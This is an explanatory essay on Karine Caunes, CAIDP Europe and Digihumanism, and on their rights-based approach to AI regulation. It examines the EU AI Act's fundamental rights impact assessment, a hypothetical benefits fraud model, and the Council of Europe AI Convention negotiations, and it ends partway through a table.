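# Karine Caunes and the digital humanism agenda of Digihumanism

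## Who Karine Caunes is and what digital humanism means

Karine Caunes is a scholar of European Union law who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. She is editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal* and executive director of Digihumanism, the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism. Digital humanism is the view that human values and needs should shape digital technology, instead of technology shaping people. Philosophers and computer scientists have written much of the literature on it, but Caunes approaches it as a lawyer. She and her organisations have proposed a legal framework in which fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law set the conditions for building or using AI.

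### Career and organisations

Caunes holds a doctorate in EU and comparative law from the European University Institute and has been a research fellow at New York University and a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School. CAIDP Europe's staff page, *Karine Caunes*, lists data protection, fundamental rights, disability, asylum and migration among the subjects she has taught. RegHorizon's older profile, *Karine Caunes*, also lists a post as senior lawyer and course director for European public law at the Academy of European Law. In several of the fields she has taught, officials make decisions about individuals, sometimes based on files those people have never seen. Much of a lawyer's work there is finding out who has to answer for the decision, which is also a concern throughout the AI framework.

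Caunes did much of her AI work through the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based non-profit whose executive director is the lawyer Marc Rotenberg. She was its Global Program Director, sat on its board, and ran its main report, the AI and Democratic Values Index, which assesses the AI policies of 80 countries. According to *Karine Caunes*, a profile from the training institute EIPA, she has also served UNESCO and the OECD as an expert on AI law and policy, and she represented CAIDP in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

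In May 2024 CAIDP launched a Brussels organisation, CAIDP Europe, with Caunes as director. CAIDP wants a fairer society based on fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, and CAIDP Europe describes its contribution as implementing the EU AI Act. Charitable foundations, individual donors and, in the launch phase, CAIDP itself provided most of CAIDP Europe's funding. Its strategy papers are the fullest written version of the framework, but they set out the positions of an organisation Caunes directed, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than something she wrote or signed.

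By April 2026, Caunes had a new title, executive director of the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026), for a meeting of its committee on new digital technologies, gives her that title and includes the Centre among the new groups asking for observer status. CAIDP has a separate entry, with Rotenberg and others as its representatives. The committee also handled the two organisations differently. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), it admitted observers from the previous AI committee by written procedure, while new applicants had to go through a hearing. Both organisations are now among the 34 observers officially listed on the Council of Europe's *Civil Society* page.

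This shows that Digihumanism and CAIDP are two organisations. It is unclear when Digihumanism began and whether it is CAIDP Europe under a new name, its successor or a separate body. EIPA's undated profile of Caunes still lists her in the CAIDP Europe post.

The closest thing to a mission statement for Digihumanism is a line in CPDP's conference biography *Karine Caunes*, which credits her with "global initiatives promoting rights-based, democratic approaches to AI governance and digital policy". The wording is close to CAIDP Europe's, so the older papers are a reasonable guide to what the new centre stands for, though probably not to every detail.

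### The Vienna Manifesto

Digital humanism is also the name of a movement, which Informatics Europe's *Digital Humanism* traces to April 2019, when the informatics faculty of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, held a workshop on the idea. The participants produced the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism.

The manifesto starts from the claim that people who build digital systems make choices, deliberately or not, that carry values, economic interests and assumptions about how the world is or ought to be. For example, when a feed ranks posts by how long they hold a reader's attention, somebody chose that measure and could have chosen another. If the effects of technology follow from such choices, they are not inevitable, and other people may ask those who made the choices to justify them.

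An advertising company could accept this argument and still prioritize attention, because the argument doesn't establish which choices are good. The signatories use universal human rights as the standard, with democracy and inclusion as aims of design. They also want laws to follow from broad public debate, regulators to act against technology monopolies, and humans to keep making the decisions that could affect human rights.

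Others in the movement start from a different premise. In *Digital humanism*, Staudacher calls digital technologies ambivalent and argues for an "instrumental approach" to them, saying that whether they make life more humane depends on how people use and develop them. This is mostly compatible with the manifesto's main point that technology isn't neutral, because it includes development as well as use, although the word "instrumental" can suggest neutrality. The difference in emphasis still matters for regulation. Someone who thinks the trouble lies in use will want rules for users, while someone who thinks values enter during design will want rules for the companies that build the systems.

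The manifesto predates ChatGPT, but Prem, in *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, finds its diagnosis still largely valid. Prem calls this surprising, given how much generative AI has changed the way people work and whom they ask for advice.

The Digital Humanism Initiative, which grew out of the workshop, describes its subject as technology development and policy that start from human rights, democracy, inclusion and diversity. Caunes's organisations use nearly the same words, and the two sides also agree in current politics. The initiative has defended European digital regulation against pressure from the US administration and from deregulators in Europe, and a European Parliament committee discussed its petition on the subject in July 2025. Rotenberg gave a lecture in the initiative's series that November. The initiative's *Program overview* listed his topics as red lines for AI and the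 Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to amend EU digital laws. These links consist of shared views and a personal acquaintance, and no formal tie between the initiative and Digihumanism is on record.

### Two European bodies and three legal texts

Caunes's version of digital humanism relies on European law, which involves two organisations with easily confused names. The European Union has 27 member states and its own legislature and courts, and its regulations apply directly in every member state. The Council of Europe is a separate, larger human rights organisation with 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. It works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them.

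The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out rights such as human dignity, data protection and a fair trial. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It mostly doesn't bind private companies directly, which is a serious gap because they build most AI.

The EU AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. It bans some practices and puts duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use high-risk systems, and on the makers of general-purpose models. Its stated purpose, as quoted in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), covers health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The EU gave final approval to the part of the Digital Omnibus that revises the Act on 29 June 2026, according to news published alongside Homo Digitalis' *11 Civil Society Organizations Submit Joint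 Recommendations*.

The third text is the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *Council of Europe adopts Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Radel-Cormann (2024) describes it as a set of general principles and obligations for the states that sign. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Convention leaves much more to each state than the AI Act, which has detailed rules for products and uses.

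### From values to rights

Rotenberg's chapter "Human Rights Alignment", in the movement's own textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), is probably the best link between the Vienna movement and the lawyers. AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, and Rotenberg applies the word to legislation. He traces the rules for AI from the OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation to the AI Act and the Convention, which were both still drafts when he wrote. He asks whether these rules align with the norms that underlie a democratic society, which he lists as fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. CAIDP's mission lists the same three.

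Software that tracks job applicants shows how digital humanism changes when a lawyer takes it over. The philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter, whom Carrigan quotes at length in *What is digital humanism?*, mention this software and worry that people hand responsibility to such tools. They want digital technology to serve freedom, reason and responsibility, an "Enlightenment 2.0". On that view, something has gone wrong once a manager can no longer give a reason for turning an applicant down, even if the decision happened to be a good one.

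*Digital humanism prioritises collective good and sustainability in digital design* treats digital humanism as a design approach that puts dignity, freedom, autonomy and individual rights first. For the hiring tool, this might mean an interface that tells applicants what information the tool uses, or one that requires recruiters to read an application before rejecting it. Companies can choose whether to do any of this.

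The lawyer wants to know which right is at stake, who owes the matching duty, and what the rejected applicant can do about a breach. The Charter protects the rights to non-discrimination and data protection, and it provides for an effective remedy before a court. The AI Act places duties on both the business that sells the tool and the business that uses it. These rights are of little use to an applicant who cannot find out that software rejected her or who has nowhere to complain.

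CAIDP Europe's strategy papers repeatedly turn broad phrases into specific demands. "Human-centric AI" could mean almost anything, and technology companies use the phrase freely. *Strategic Priority 1* lists what it requires: enforcement of algorithmic transparency, data protection and non-discrimination, impact assessments that use the Charter as their benchmark, and sanctions for violations. The organisation calls this a rights-based approach, meaning regulation that starts from rights nobody may violate, whatever the benefits of a system. The aim is to "put back the human at the start, center and end of innovation".

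CAIDP Europe takes the same approach to democracy, where it is harder to apply. Article 2 of the EU's founding treaty names democracy as a value, which gives an individual claimant very little to take to court. *Strategic Priority 2* proposes to make it a working legal concept by "plugging" it to particular Charter rights that a voter can invoke, such as freedom of thought and expression, non-discrimination and the vote. But each of these rights belongs to a person, and some of the organisation's concerns, such as AI systems amplifying polarisation over many years, may damage public life without clearly violating any particular person's rights. CAIDP Europe seems to recognise this difficulty, because it also asks authorities to apply the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws together, with democracy as a common thread.

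### The trouble with "the human"

The main philosophical objection to digital humanism concerns the word "humanism". Coeckelbergh (2024), in *A conceptual analysis and an argument*, asks what digital humanism means and argues for a more critical, more political and "posthumanist" version. Prem (2024), a spokesman for the movement, also examines its principles from a critical post-humanist angle in *Principles of digital humanism*. In the same journal that year, Antonio Lucci and Andrea Osti criticised the movement's anthropological foundations, meaning its assumptions about what a human being is.

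Post-humanism, in this sense, is a criticism of the humanist tradition. Its argument is roughly that "human", in a phrase like "human-centric", works as a standard, and someone has to decide who meets it. In the past, the people who decided tended to take themselves as the model, which meant European, male, educated and healthy. Women, colonised peoples and disabled people counted for less. A programme that puts "the human" at the centre without saying who that is could repeat this exclusion, or be so vague that any company can sign up to it. Tools also change the people who use them. Writing changed how people remember and argue, and phones are doing something similar now, so it's hard to find a human nature that was complete before technology and that technology could now be made to serve.

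A legal list of rights deals fairly well with the vagueness. Many articles of the Charter begin with "everyone", and a judge can apply them without a theory of human nature. A court deciding whether a hiring tool discriminates looks at grounds the Charter names, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Some vagueness remains, because the Charter doesn't define "dignity" and lets legislators limit most rights where the limit is proportionate, a test on which reasonable judges differ.

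The list deals less well with exclusion. A ban on discrimination responds to the old humanism, and people whom that humanism left out have won cases with it. But some rights still don't reach everyone. The Charter reserves the vote in European Parliament elections for EU citizens, and an asylum seeker may have a right on paper but no lawyer and no time to use it. Caunes has taught asylum and migration, so she almost certainly knows about the problem. The framework has to address it through remedies, because the list alone is not enough.

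Post-humanists also object that a human-centred frame overlooks animals and ecosystems. European law mentions the environment, both in the Charter and in the AI Act's purpose, but gives it no rights. CAIDP Europe's *Our Values* refers to a right to a sustainable environment and bases two staff rules on it. Staff normally don't fly to places within six hours by train, and they avoid AI systems that use more energy than necessary. This is a serious commitment for a small office, but the right still belongs to humans. It doesn't answer critics who reject the human-centred frame altogether, and a lawyer working with existing law probably can't answer them either.

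Of these demands, CAIDP Europe comes closest to meeting Coeckelbergh's call for a more political digital humanism. On the same page, the organisation describes an AI revolution that widens the inequality between those behind it and everyone else, and reports who met with EU policymakers while the AI Act was being negotiated. In 2023, members of the European Parliament registered 227 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society, and one with academics and research institutes.

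## Fundamental rights as the test for AI systems

According to CAIDP Europe, the idea that innovation and the protection of rights inherently conflict spread in policy circles during the drafting of the AI Act. The organisation's first strategic priority rejects this idea as a "fake narrative". The organisation argues that since at least the Enlightenment, people have defined and measured innovation by how much it improves the human condition and serves the common good. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that violating people's rights makes their condition worse. If both claims hold, a system that violates rights fails as innovation, so there is no trade-off between the two.

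The historical premise is doubtful. Economists usually count a new product or process as an innovation once somebody uses it, whether or not anyone is better off. CAIDP Europe could reasonably answer that it means what innovation ought to be, but then we can't use its definition to determine whether a particular rule delays a useful product. If paperwork delays a good cancer-screening tool for two years, that is a loss by the organisation's own measure. One can deny an "inherent" conflict and still expect conflicts in particular cases.

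CAIDP Europe also warns that once regulators assume society must accept risks, they slide towards accepting human rights violations as "collateral damage", which limits accountability. The organisation appeals to "the dark side of our history" without naming episodes. The slide could happen, for example, if an authority approves a level of risk for a whole population and a person who is later harmed struggles to show that anyone did wrong. But it isn't inevitable, since medicines regulators accept side effects and injured patients can still sue manufacturers.

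Caunes's own recorded statements are milder. When EU governments approved the Act in May 2024, CAIDP's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act* quoted her calling it "a historic achievement" and asking for an emphasis on fundamental rights "to ensure trustworthy AI".

### Rights and risks in the same law

A risk-based law imposes stricter duties on AI systems or uses with a higher estimated risk. Regulators applying it can weigh serious harm to a hundred people against a small benefit to a million. Under a rights-based law, each of the hundred has a claim that a small benefit to others doesn't override.

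The EU Charter's proportionality test narrows the gap in practice. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate, and whoever imposes the limit has to justify it. The test also protects companies. When EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, they had to explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) why the ban was a proportionate limit on free expression and the freedom to run a business.

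The AI Act uses both approaches. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) lists its four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The bans on unacceptable risks work much like rights, since social scoring stays illegal however useful an authority finds it. For high-risk systems, the Act works more like product safety law, requiring documentation, testing and human oversight. It sets no requirements for most AI systems.

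Part of the reason is that lawmakers based the Act mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market, so they wrote much of it as a law about products and added fundamental rights to its purpose. Political compromise also played a part. One AI company told Hacker, Kilian and Costas, for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), that the law had tried to do "everything for everyone".

The Act's text gives grounds for CAIDP Europe's warning. As Hacker and colleagues explain, a system legally "presents a risk" only when its effect on health, safety or rights exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. Some level of harm to rights therefore counts as acceptable. But Article 82 allows authorities to order corrections to a high-risk system that complies with the Act and still endangers rights, so compliance is not a complete defence.

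### The impact assessment in Article 27

The Act comes closest to a rights test in the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Only some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must carry one out: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses hiring software normally does not have to, although the Act treats such software as high-risk.

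The deployer has to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. After the Digital Omnibus, the relevant high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules earlier.

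In the assessment, the deployer describes:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, but must update any outdated information. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office must write. If a data protection assessment already covers a point, the deployer may now refer to that assessment or copy the relevant part.

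Article 27 doesn't make the deployer wait for an answer or drop a system whose assessment turns out badly. Data protection law is stricter. An organisation that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

Besides the Charter benchmark, CAIDP Europe asks for repeated contributions from civil society and wants to help draft the method. Others have started work on such methods. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out elements for a model template, and ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives public authorities a five-phase process based on human rights standards.

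With the Charter as the benchmark, the assessor has to reach a legal conclusion. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the assessor to describe the likely harms and what the deployer will do about them, and an assessor can do this honestly without saying whether the use is lawful. Under the Charter, the assessor identifies the right, decides whether the system interferes with it, and then decides whether the interference is necessary and proportionate. If it isn't, the deployer has to change the system or not use it.

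### A hypothetical benefits agency

A hypothetical public agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It trains a model on past cases and uses it to rank new claims. Investigators check the top 5,000 and find 600 of the fraudulent claims. A random check of 5,000 would find about 50, so the model is much better than chance at finding fraud, but the investigators also check 4,400 honest people.

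Accuracy is a poor measure here, as Hacker and colleagues point out about fraud detection in general. The agency's model gets 4,800 claims wrong (4,400 false alarms and 400 missed frauds), so it is 95.2% accurate. A model that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate but would catch no fraud.

Suppose also that people born abroad make up a fifth of the claimants and commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else, but account for half of the false alarms. Then about 11% of honest claimants born abroad face an investigation, compared with under 3% of other honest claimants.

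The system is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reclaim them. The Act has an exemption for preparatory tasks, but it excludes systems that profile people. This system profiles people, so it would not be exempt even if the agency argued that ranking only prepares the work of human investigators.

Under Article 27 alone, the agency could record the difference as a risk of discrimination, promise that a caseworker will look at every flagged claim, set up a complaints desk, send in the form and start using the system. With the Charter as the benchmark, it has to justify a fourfold difference between groups. The 600 frauds count towards that justification, but they aren't enough on their own. It also matters whether the agency could drop some of the data and still find, say, 500 of them, and whether it stops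 payments during an investigation, which would make the interference much heavier for a family living on that money. If a less harmful method would catch nearly as much fraud, the agency should use it.

The Charter doesn't set a numerical limit on differences between groups. A fourfold difference between groups with the same fraud rate is hard to defend, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about a difference of 20%. The Charter also applies only where there is a link to EU law. Benefit rules are mostly national, so that link would probably have to come from data protection law or the AI Act itself.

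The example resembles real events. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and a risk model it used included nationality as a factor. CAIDP Europe cites a Dutch childcare case in its comments to the Dutch data protection authority on social scoring. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed developers, vendors and users to study high-risk AI in fields including public benefits.

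### Proposals for the Commission's guidelines

These duties apply only if the agency's software counts as an AI system. When the Commission was preparing guidelines on this question, CAIDP Europe proposed defining an AI system as a machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, "may mimic human behaviour" and can influence physical or virtual environments. It wanted the Act to cover even systems with no autonomy. It also wanted to avoid language that gives AI a personality, which fits its insistence that people remain responsible for what a system does.

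The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) instead require some autonomy, as well as the capacity to infer how to produce outputs. The Commission had little choice, because both terms are in the Act's own definition and guidelines can't amend a law. The disagreement about autonomy is also smaller than it looks, because the Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it produces a recommendation by itself from data typed in by a clerk.

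The inference requirement makes more difference, because the Commission excludes software that only follows rules written by people, along with some simple statistical methods. If the benefits agency replaced its model with a points table drawn up by officials, the table would probably fall outside the Act, even if it singled out the same claimants. The Commission mentions logistic regression, a standard method for scoring risk, in a passage on excluded optimisation methods, but gives fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. An agency that ranked claims by logistic regression could therefore cite either passage to support its position.

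CAIDP Europe's definition would cover all these versions, which is its main attraction for anyone who cares about the effect on the claimant. But it would also seem to cover an ordinary spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The proposed wording doesn't draw the clear line the organisation says it wants between simple software and systems that affect safety or rights.

CAIDP Europe also asked the Commission to say explicitly that the bans in Article 5 cover private companies, and to distinguish between placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, with duties for each. The Act already does much of this. Most of the bans don't limit who carries out the practice, and Article 5 covers all three activities, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission's separate guidelines on the bans define "use" and "placing on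 the market", according to LexisNexis' *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), so CAIDP Europe got at least part of the distinction it asked for.

CAIDP Europe wants authorities to treat dark patterns, such as a cancel button that users can barely find, as manipulative or deceptive techniques. But Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation only where it materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A trick that costs each of a million customers ten euros might not qualify. The organisation also asked for a ban on systems "impeding fundamental rights", which would turn a list of specific practices into a general clause, a change only lawmakers could make. Both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

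For transparency and human review, CAIDP Europe relies on the EU Court of Justice's judgment in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, on the screening of airline passengers' data. It reads the judgment as requiring that systems work transparently and give traceable results, and that the people affected can understand how the criteria and the program work. On this reading, decisions about fundamental rights must also follow criteria fixed in advance and be reviewed by a human.

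The reading suits the benefits agency well because the agency is also a public authority that screens large numbers of mostly innocent people. A claimant could learn why the model ranked her claim so high, and someone would read her file before stopping a payment. If the agency let the ranking stop payments automatically, the Commission's guidelines would class the output as a decision rather than a recommendation. It is less clear how far a judgment about state screening applies to private business, and criteria fixed in advance are hard to require of a model that keeps learning after its release.

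### Who writes the technical standards

The Act requires companies to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to deal with bias, but engineers need more precise standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Whoever writes the standard therefore has a large say in what the law means in practice. CAIDP Europe fears that "BigTech" will use the process "to rewrite the rules of the game", and promises to check the standards against the Act and go to court if necessary.

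The evidence on who takes part gives this fear some support. Hacker and colleagues count more than 300 experts working on roughly 35 standardisation activities, and report that large companies dominate the committees, often with big US technology and consulting firms in the majority. Small companies and civil society groups can rarely spare the staff to take part. These findings are notable because an industry body, the German AI Association, supported the study. The standards also typically cost €100 to €300 each to read, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to those that form part of EU law. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, covers the process for people outside it in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

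Still, sitting on a standards committee doesn't give someone the power to legislate, because the Commission assesses each standard before publishing the reference, and a standard cannot repeal the Act. The presumption covers requirements for the systems themselves, so it mostly excludes the FRIA, which is a duty on users. Standards also have defenders in civil society. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, told the researchers that programmers know what to do with a standard but not with a law.

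### The cost to firms

Many companies would say that all this is too vague and too expensive, and the study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas is a useful record of their case. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it. The researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose civil society groups and companies of different sizes to get a range of views, then coded the transcripts for common themes.

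Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, but the companies had many complaints about the details. The bank N26 estimated a 90% overlap between one of the Act's assessments and German banking rules it already follows. The forklift maker Jungheinrich complained of having to keep "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. Some firms limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business as a result, and others put off compliance until there is somebody to enforce it. Small firms expect to suffer most, because they have no legal department to share the work.

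The legal analysis predicts that the FRIA will become a questionnaire that deployers fill in with automated tools, a "paper tiger" with costs and little effect. It also questions whether the Act can require banks and insurers to assess every Charter right, because the Court of Justice has applied only a few of those rights, such as non-discrimination, directly between private parties. It proposes that deployers instead assess risks to "interests protected by fundamental rights", which would move the test back towards risk, the opposite of what CAIDP Europe wants.

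The study shows that rules meant to protect rights can slow companies down, at least by the companies' own account. This is evidence against the claim that such rules do not hinder innovation. The study can't show how common or how large the effect is, because 15 interviews with deliberately chosen organisations are not a representative sample, and the high-risk duties had not yet started at the time of the interviews. The researchers also didn't measure whether the delayed products would have improved anyone's life, which is what CAIDP Europe means by innovation.

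This evidence doesn't refute the claim that there is no inherent conflict. Many of the complaints concern duplicate paperwork, missing standards and unclear guidance, which lawmakers could fix without removing anyone's rights, and Hacker and colleagues themselves call for clarification, not deregulation. But the companies' answers don't fully support either side. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes AI for human resources, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" but also warned that the Act could become one of the most significant obstacles to innovation in European regulation.

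## Democracy and the reach of the Council of Europe AI Convention

The claimant in the benefits example can at least say what happened to her. But suppose a video platform ranks clips by watch time, and before an election the ranking favours false stories about one candidate. Few voters could show that the feed changed their vote or violated one of their rights. The link to Charter rights in CAIDP Europe's proposal on democracy helps little here, but the proposal's other part, a joint reading of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, may help more.

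The DSA and the AI Act each cover part of the problem. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from their ranking systems. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence how people vote, which is not the purpose of a feed built to maximise watch time. The Act's ban on manipulation might apply, but only if the feed causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

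A joint reading could help with that last condition, because an authority could count damage to an election as significant harm. CAIDP Europe also wants European and national authorities to coordinate, so that a platform regulator could share what it learns about a feed with the body enforcing the AI Act. It plans to bring cases under the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of a group. An organisation seeking an order to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any individual suffered a loss, which would help in the election example. But the directive protects consumers, and it is unclear whether a court would accept harm to people as voters.

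In 2018 the EU Court of Justice gave legal force to the rule of law, one of the values in Article 2 of the EU Treaty, by linking it to a treaty article on effective judicial protection. It has since used that link against governments that weakened their courts. Democracy is harder to enforce this way. The Charter's voting rights cover only European Parliament and municipal elections, so the link is weakest for national elections and referendums. A regulator also can't work out from the word "democracy" how much polarisation is too much, and an authority that acted against a feed on this ground could itself restrict free expression. The proposal is probably more useful for interpreting existing duties than for creating new ones.

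The Council of Europe's AI Convention goes further in one respect, because it gives states a duty concerning democracy itself. Article 5 requires them to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. States have this duty even if no voter can prove a violation, but it requires an effort rather than a result, and Article 5 gives voters no individual right.

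### The negotiations

The treaty was the main test of the framework because governments had agreed to negotiate on the framework's own terms of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Caunes represented CAIDP, which was an observer and, unlike the member states, had no vote.

The first drafts were close to what civil society groups wanted. Stoyanova (2025) compares the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The June 2022 draft covered AI activities by both public and private actors. It also gave the people affected specific rights, including the rights to access relevant records, obtain human review, and know that they were dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped both the direct coverage of private actors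 and the specific rights, and later versions did not restore them.

In January 2023, between those two drafts, civil society lost its access to the drafting. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains that a new drafting group was open only to potential signatories, while observers kept their place in the plenary sessions. CAIDP and three other organisations objected in a joint statement, pointing to more than two years of constructive work on the project. CAIDP reproduces the statement in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

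The best account of the governments' positions is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi). It relies on press reports and seven interviews, including with a government negotiator, a Commission official and a civil society representative. Outsiders can't easily check the account because the official records of states' positions are confidential.

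According to Hoxtell, governments wanted a closed group to work faster and stop leaks. The Commission at first preferred an open process but gave way. Confidentiality also made it hard for observers to consult their members about the drafts. The Parliamentary Assembly's representative, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, had no access to the drafting group either. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she reports that the group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, too late for the plenary to debate them meaningfully.

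The closed doors are a poor explanation for the weaker text, because observers had no vote in either room and better access for civil society would not have removed governments' reasons for opposing rules for companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had not agreed on rules for companies and the administration could not promise them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, while allowing states to opt out. The US side mostly won, although the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies.

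The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that disrespect human rights could not join while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. The Americans eventually accepted the exemption.

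On 5 March 2024, CAIDP and other groups signed the *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States*, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. The committee finished its text that month without making either change. According to Hoxtell, civil society did win some smaller points, including a duty to assess AI's impact on human rights and a condition on the security exemption.

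CAIDP said it was disappointed but recognised the significance of the outcome. CAIDP Europe also published an article, "Is the Council of Europe losing its compass?", under the organisation's name. Caunes did not sign it, so it is evidence of the organisation's view but not necessarily of hers.

### What Article 3 covers

Article 3 requires each state to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, such as companies that provide public services under contract. The hypothetical benefits agency therefore couldn't escape the treaty by hiring a contractor to run its fraud model.

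For all other private actors, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration at any time.

Hoxtell calls this an exemption for most private sector activity. That slightly overstates it, because no state may simply ignore companies, but the alternative measures can be weak. The treaty's explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, allows voluntary measures and doesn't necessarily require new legislation.

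Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. If both countries ratified the treaty and a private company in each used the same software to rank job applicants, Norway would have to make sure that the treaty's rules on transparency, accountability and remedies applied to its company. Ukraine could pass an equally strict law, but it could also try to manage the risks with guidance and a voluntary code for employers. If Ukraine's public employment service used the software, however, the full set of obligations would apply.

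The gap may be smaller in practice. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since even the first leaves a state much freedom in how it regulates. EU law also pushes both countries toward similar regulation, because Norway adopts most single market rules and Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership.

A state doesn't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty, with no such condition. Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

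Neither exemption suspends human rights law, and the European Convention on Human Rights still binds the Council of Europe's members. But a state can avoid the treaty's additional duties, such as those on transparency and oversight of AI. These duties matter a great deal for secret systems, because people rarely challenge surveillance they don't know about.

"National security" can also cover many uses of AI. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, cites face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. CAIDP Europe worries that the exemption will gradually extend to all police work, especially as authorities use the same system for several purposes. A police force might buy face recognition to find terrorists and later use it on shoplifters. The shoplifting case should fall under the treaty, but Article 3 doesn't define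 national security or provide for anyone to check how governments use the term. CAIDP Europe therefore wants states to keep a dedicated register of national security AI and to cover it in their national AI strategies.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's requests

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on every Council of Europe treaty before the Committee of Ministers adopts it, but it can't force changes. It unanimously approved its opinion on the AI treaty on 18 April 2024 (date from Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*).

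The Assembly welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". It noted that European human rights law already requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors. Its proposed amendments included these four:

| The Assembly's request | The adopted treaty |
|---|---|
| Allow restrictions for national security and defence only where necessary | States need not apply the treaty to national security, and defence stays outside it |
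| Name "free and fair elections" in Article 5 | Article 5 doesn't mention elections |
| Add a principle on health and the environment | No such principle, though the preamble mentions both |
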